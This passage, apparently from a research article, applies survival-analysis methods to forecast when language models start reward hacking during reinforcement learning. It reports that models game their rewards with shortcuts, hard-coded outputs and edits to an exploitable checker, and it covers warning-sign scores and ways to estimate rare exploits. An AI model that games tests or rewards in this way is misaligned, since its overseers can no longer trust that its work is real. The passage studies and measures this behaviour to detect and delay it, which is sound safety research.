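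Prompt order can give the hazard any shape. If a few prompts are especially likely to spread the exploit, runs that share a fixed order should show a burst of onsets soon after those prompts appear, and shuffling the order for each run should smooth out the burst. Deng and colleagues' simulator estimates how much hacking on one prompt encourages hacking on the others. The example answers from the three highest-ranked prompts all contain shortcuts or hard-coded outputs. A direct test would be to move such prompts a hundred steps later, which should delay the burst by the same amount.

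Order could also be the hidden difference between runs. To test this, researchers could train several seeds with each of five orders. If each run has a constant hazard that depends only on its order, the hazard should stay constant among runs that share an order but fall when all the runs are pooled.

### Logging the first exploit

One of these experiments needs no extra training. With step-by-step records like those of Deng and colleagues, we can measure both the number of steps until the first exploit and the number from there to onset, which is the growth time. If the exploit is rare and sampled at a fixed rate, the time to the first exploit should vary widely between runs, while the growth time should be similar. If the exploit was present from the start, nearly all the variation should be in the growth time. In the two-stage example with 400 and 100 steps, the logs would show which stage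 took longer.

They would also show an effect of the learning rate. First exploits should keep appearing at a steady rate, but those that appear late should take longer to spread. Runs that sampled an exploit but never reached onset also belong in this analysis, with their growth times treated as right-censored.

Because the first exploit is not always the one that spreads, researchers should also count the exploits at every step.

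Labelling errors matter far more when timing the first exploit than when timing a 50% threshold. If a detector wrongly flags one honest rollout in 10,000, a run with 256 rollouts per step will have its first false positive after about 40 steps on average. If the real exploit occurs only once in 100,000 rollouts, most of the recorded first times would be false positives. Someone should therefore read the first few flagged answers in every run before using their recorded times.

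## Relating onset to the recipe and the state of the run

Changing one part of a recipe at a time shows how that part affects onset, but it takes many runs. Regression models can combine runs of different recipes to estimate several effects at once. They can also use measurements from a run in progress to forecast its onset. Each model assumes a particular form for the effect of a recipe change, so the choice of model should depend on what the change does to training.

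### Multiplying the hazard or stretching the clock

Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, describe the two main kinds of model. The Cox model multiplies the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Each x is a feature of the recipe, such as its learning rate, and h₀(t) is the hazard when every feature is zero. h₀(t) can have any shape, but the model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every step. For a one-unit increase in x, this factor is exp(b), which is called the hazard ratio.

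The accelerated failure time model instead stretches or compresses the time axis:

S(t) = S₀(φt).

If φ is 0.5, every onset takes twice as many steps.

The ten invented runs show how the two models differ. Suppose a new recipe halves the hazard. The new survival function is then the square root of the old one, so the share of runs still unhacked at step 400 rises from 0.36 to 0.60. Halving the pace also gives 0.60, which was the old value at step 200. But at step 150, halving the hazard gives √0.60, or 0.77, while halving the pace gives 1.00 because the first onset moves from step 80 to step 160. The two models coincide if onset steps follow a Weibull distribution with shape k, in which case multiplying the pace by φ multiplies the hazard by φ^k.

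The Cox model suits an increase in rollouts per step if the exploit is rare, because the hazard of the first exploit is then about Np. An accelerated failure time model better describes a lower learning rate, because an exploit that is already spreading needs more updates to reach 50%. Neither model is exact when onset includes both a search and a period of growth. In the earlier example, where the search averages 400 steps and growth averages 100, halving the learning rate might double only the growth. The mean onset would then rise from step 500 to step 600, whereas doubling both periods would raise it to step 1,000.

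The learning-rate schedule matters too. Deng and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00003 in one recipe and 0.00007 in the other seven, all with cosine decay. If progress towards onset depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, a complete run at the lower rate gets only as far as a run at the higher rate does in its first 22% of steps. This would explain why none of the ten runs at the lower rate appears to have reached a 50% hack rate.

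### Prompt order and crossing hazards

Changing the prompt order can raise the hazard at some steps and lower it at others. Suppose one recipe puts the most hackable prompts in the first 200 steps and another puts them in the last 200:

| Hackable prompts | Hazard, steps 1–200 | Hazard, steps 201–400 | Unhacked at step 200 | Unhacked at step 400 | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004 | 0.001 | 45% | 37% | 219 |
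| Last | 0.001 | 0.004 | 82% | 37% | 294 |

The hazard ratio is 4 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. A Cox model with one coefficient for order, fitted to many runs of both recipes, would give a ratio of about 1.3, which describes neither half and obscures the large difference at step 200. That difference matters most to someone who plans to stop training at that step.

The log-rank test has a similar weakness. It compares the number of onsets in each group with the number expected if both had the same hazard, so an early excess can cancel a later shortage. Even when the hazards don't cross, the test gives a p-value but no estimate of the size of the effect, as Bradburn and colleagues note.

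Crossing hazards do not prove that a change made training safer at some steps. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* recounts the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's argument that frailty can make a consistently harmful exposure look protective later on, not just less harmful. In the earlier frailty example, a new recipe that doubled the hazard in every run would have a pooled hazard ratio of 2 at first but only about 1.1 by step 200. If the low-risk runs had a hazard of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the ratio at step 200 would be about 0.4, even though the new recipe still doubled the hazard in every run.

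An accelerated failure time model handles this case better. Doubling a constant hazard halves the typical time to onset, so the pooled survival curve reaches each level in exactly half the time, whatever the mixture of runs. *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* notes that, in general, omitting features unrelated to the one under study leaves that feature's time ratio unchanged but can change its hazard ratio.

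Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, recommend comparing survival probabilities directly and warn against reading a hazard ratio as a ratio of risks. If a recipe doubled the hazard of the ten invented runs, the share that had begun hacking by step 400 would rise from 64% to 87%, an increase by a factor of only 1.36. Two Kaplan-Meier curves and their restricted means would show such a difference without assuming a constant hazard ratio.

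### How many predictors the onsets can support

A common rule for Cox models is to have at least ten events per predictor. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, trace it to simulations based on one data set of 673 patients. They tested it by repeatedly sampling from the records of about two million patients. Ten events per predictor worked reasonably well in small models, but models with several rare yes-or-no predictors needed at least 20. With only two events per predictor, 419 of 1,000 models with seven predictors and 993 of 1,000 models with 12 predictors failed to produce a stable estimate.

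Ten onsets can support one predictor. Twenty can support two at most, or only one if that predictor is a setting that few runs have. The number of recipes also limits what the data can show. Eighty runs of eight recipes contain only eight combinations of settings. If only one recipe has a low learning rate, the data can't separate the effect of that rate from the effect of anything else peculiar to that recipe.

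If no run hacked under a setting, the best-fitting hazard ratio for that setting is zero and the usual standard error is meaningless. Ogundimu and colleagues suggest penalized likelihood when events are few. It pulls extreme estimates back towards a ratio of 1, which gives a nonzero estimate but can't make up for the lack of observed onsets.

### Simulating a recipe before training

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, models training itself instead of using a few regression coefficients. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers. The starting probabilities are the shares of each kind in a sample of the untrained model's answers.

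At each simulated step, the program picks the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws the planned number of rollouts from their current probabilities. It computes each rollout's advantage as GRPO does. The sampled correct and hacking answers then change the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.

The program makes these changes on a logarithmic scale. Let Δ be the change so far in the log-ratio of hacking to other answers on one prompt. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

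Δ_new = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b),

where ρ follows the learning rate. The batch determines both A, which strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b, which adds a new push. For example, if a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% others, raising Δ from 0 to 1 increases the share of hacks to 2.7%.

The program needs an estimate of how strongly an answer to one prompt affects the others. With 992 prompts there are almost a million pairs, far too many to estimate separately from a few runs. SimHack instead gives each prompt one short list of numbers for its influence on other prompts and another for their influence on it. Deng and colleagues chose the numbers that made the step-by-step behaviour in ten runs of one Qwen3-0.6B recipe most probable. They then simulated each new recipe 100 times and used the steps at which the simulated runs crossed 50% as the predicted onset distribution.

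Across eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B, the simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.85. Leaving out the low-learning-rate recipe, where both methods had zero error, raises the simulator's average error to 12.9%.

SimHack did less well on early onsets. Its average loss for the 20th percentile was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% from five real runs, and it did worse than those runs on three of the eight recipes. The earliest onsets matter more than the median to someone choosing a safe training length. Very rare exploits are also a problem, because if none appears in the initial sample, the program substitutes an arbitrary small positive probability, and the simulated wait for the first exploit depends on it.

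The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model, and simulating another recipe takes almost no compute. Deng and colleagues used simulation to screen prompt orders, then trained real models on four hand-designed orders that had done well. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

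The delay was measured in new training runs, so it isn't just the result of picking lucky simulations. But the gain over a random order alone may be smaller, because two of the simpler orders, one that put the most hackable prompts first and one that put easy problems first, led to early hacking. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

More rollouts per prompt also made onset earlier. SimHack averages the influence of each prompt's rollouts, so adding rollouts does not automatically make the update larger.

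### A higher starting rate and a later onset

Deng and colleagues also found that a starting model with a higher hack rate can take much longer to reach 50% than one with a lower rate. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiment, rarer words took longer to spread, but that experiment changed only the rewarded word and kept the model and prompt the same. The two results need not conflict, because starting models also differ in how well they solve the problems, how quickly they learn and how readily an exploit on one prompt carries over to others. If growth time is inversely proportional to the exploit rate, a model with half the exploit rate of another but three times the growth speed will still reach onset first.

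The average exploit rate also doesn't show how exploits are distributed across prompts. Suppose two models both hack in 1% of answers. One hacks 1% of the time on every prompt, while the other always hacks on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. In the second model, all answers to a hackable prompt get the same reward, so GRPO gives them zero advantage and the exploit does not spread. A regression should therefore include the baseline exploit rate alongside the model and prompt difficulty, and the rate's coefficient may not carry over to a new model.

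A near-zero hacking rate at the start of reinforcement learning can hide important differences in a model's earlier training. *Countdown-Code*, which uses arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker, first fine-tuned several models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. All the models began reinforcement learning with almost no hacking, but in the susceptible ones it rose sharply within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked without this fine-tuning, peaked at rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning.

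The cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, seem to have caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

A further test kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that demonstrated cheating between 5%, 10% and 20%. In all three small models, hacking rose most slowly with 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the hack rate eventually reached about 80% with every share, so the share of cheating examples mainly changed the timing, as in an accelerated failure time model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hack rate with 5% levelled off near 19%. Rescaling time cannot explain that plateau, and with a 50% threshold the run would have no onset.

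### Measurements that change during a run

The starting recipe can't explain why two runs with identical settings begin reward hacking at different steps. To help explain the difference, a Cox model can include a value x(t) that changes during the run. *Comparing machine learning approaches to incorporate time-varying covariates in predicting cancer survival* describes the usual data format, which has one row for each interval in which the value is treated as constant, similar to the format for discrete-time regression. Each row should use the measurement from the start of its interval, so that the model doesn't predict onset using information from after it occurred.

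*Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* distinguishes external values from internal ones. A planned learning rate is external because researchers know its whole path in advance, while the hack rate is internal because the run produces it. A hazard estimated from an internal value doesn't directly give the chance of reaching step 400 without reward hacking, since nobody knows what the value will be at later steps. A long-range forecast also has to predict that value, for example by simulating many possible continuations of the run.

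Including internal measurements in the model can also hide the effect of the recipe. If more rollouts make onset earlier by raising the hack rate sooner, a model that includes the current hack rate may show little effect of rollouts. That estimate would be right for comparing runs with the same current hack rate, but it would mislead someone choosing a recipe.

Sorting runs by something that happened later in training also biases the comparison. Suppose an analyst compares runs that at some point solved 60% of problems honestly with runs that never did. A run that begins hacking at step 80 has little time to reach 60%, so skill would seem protective even if it had no effect. Cancer researchers face the same problem when they compare patients who respond to a drug with those who don't, because a patient has to live long enough to respond. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is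 associated with improved overall survival* deals with this partly by choosing a fixed time, called a landmark, and classifying only the patients still alive then. With a landmark at step 100, the analyst would leave out the run that hacked at step 80, classify the other nine by their skill at step 100, and count only later onsets.

### Warning signs before the hack rate rises

Beigi and colleagues looked for a measurement that would forecast hacking before it became common. Their measurement, PRIME ("proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation"), covers a model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass.

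A 14-billion-parameter coding model was trained with a reward that it could exploit in three ways. At each checkpoint, the model received the same programming problems and solutions and answered one question about each ability. Two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5.

The abilities crossed the 0.25 threshold in this order: judging correctness at about step 27, predicting the tests at step 47, and explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, as defined by the 25% rule, began only at about step 164.

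The combined PRIME score is the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model scores at least 4 for all three abilities. It reached 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 earlier checkpoints by this score and by current hack rate. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% if the PRIME score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints with a low score that already hacked in 15% to 30% of answers averaged only 25% after the same number of steps.

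The score therefore adds information beyond the current hack rate, but it may partly reflect how far training has progressed. Both measures rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high score is probably also a later one. Grouping by current hack rate doesn't remove this effect. A Cox model with the PRIME score as a time-varying covariate would, because it compares runs at the same step to test whether those with higher scores hack sooner. For that comparison, the number of separate runs matters more than the number of checkpoints, since checkpoints from one run share a history.

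Other results suggest that the score reflects more than the number of training steps. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a random reward at about step 180, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps. When they rewarded only real solutions for 80 steps, hacking dropped from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7. After they restored the exploitable reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

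The return was fast partly because the hack rate started at 3%. But the log-odds of hacking also rose faster, by about 0.11 per step during the return compared with about 0.04 per step between steps 164 and 180 of the original training. If a model has hacked before, a low hack rate can therefore be a poor guide to how soon it will hack again.

The same score can mean a different risk in different models. In a comparison of model families, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest final score, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of answers, while Qwen2.5-Coder 14B had a score of 0.78 and hacked in 65%. A forecasting model would need to allow for these differences before pooling runs from several models.

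### Estimating exploits too rare to count

EleutherAI tested a way to measure exploits that ordinary sampling would rarely find. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b to produce exploits and collected the opening words of its reasoning. They gave these openings to the model under study and recorded how often it went on to exploit the task. They corrected for the artificial start with importance sampling, which weights each exploit by the opening's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the copy. If an opening is 1,000 times less likely in the studied model than in the copy and leads to an exploit 10% of the time, it contributes 0.01% to the estimate.

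The early estimates were far too low:

| Fine-tuning step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |

With 256 rollouts per step, the first estimate implies an average wait of about 1.3 million steps for an exploit, while the measured rate implies about 13. The measured rate at step 1 is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the gap between the two rates. A low estimate from the first method is therefore no evidence that a run is safe.

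The method failed because it looked for deliberate exploits. At step 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to real exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have found them by accident while trying to solve the problem. By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

The slope of the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. By about step 14, every kind that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than every kind that did not. But the models learned from fine-tuning examples rather than reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had never trained on exploits. Telling that model apart from one trained to exploit is much easier than predicting which of ten runs of the same recipe will hack first.
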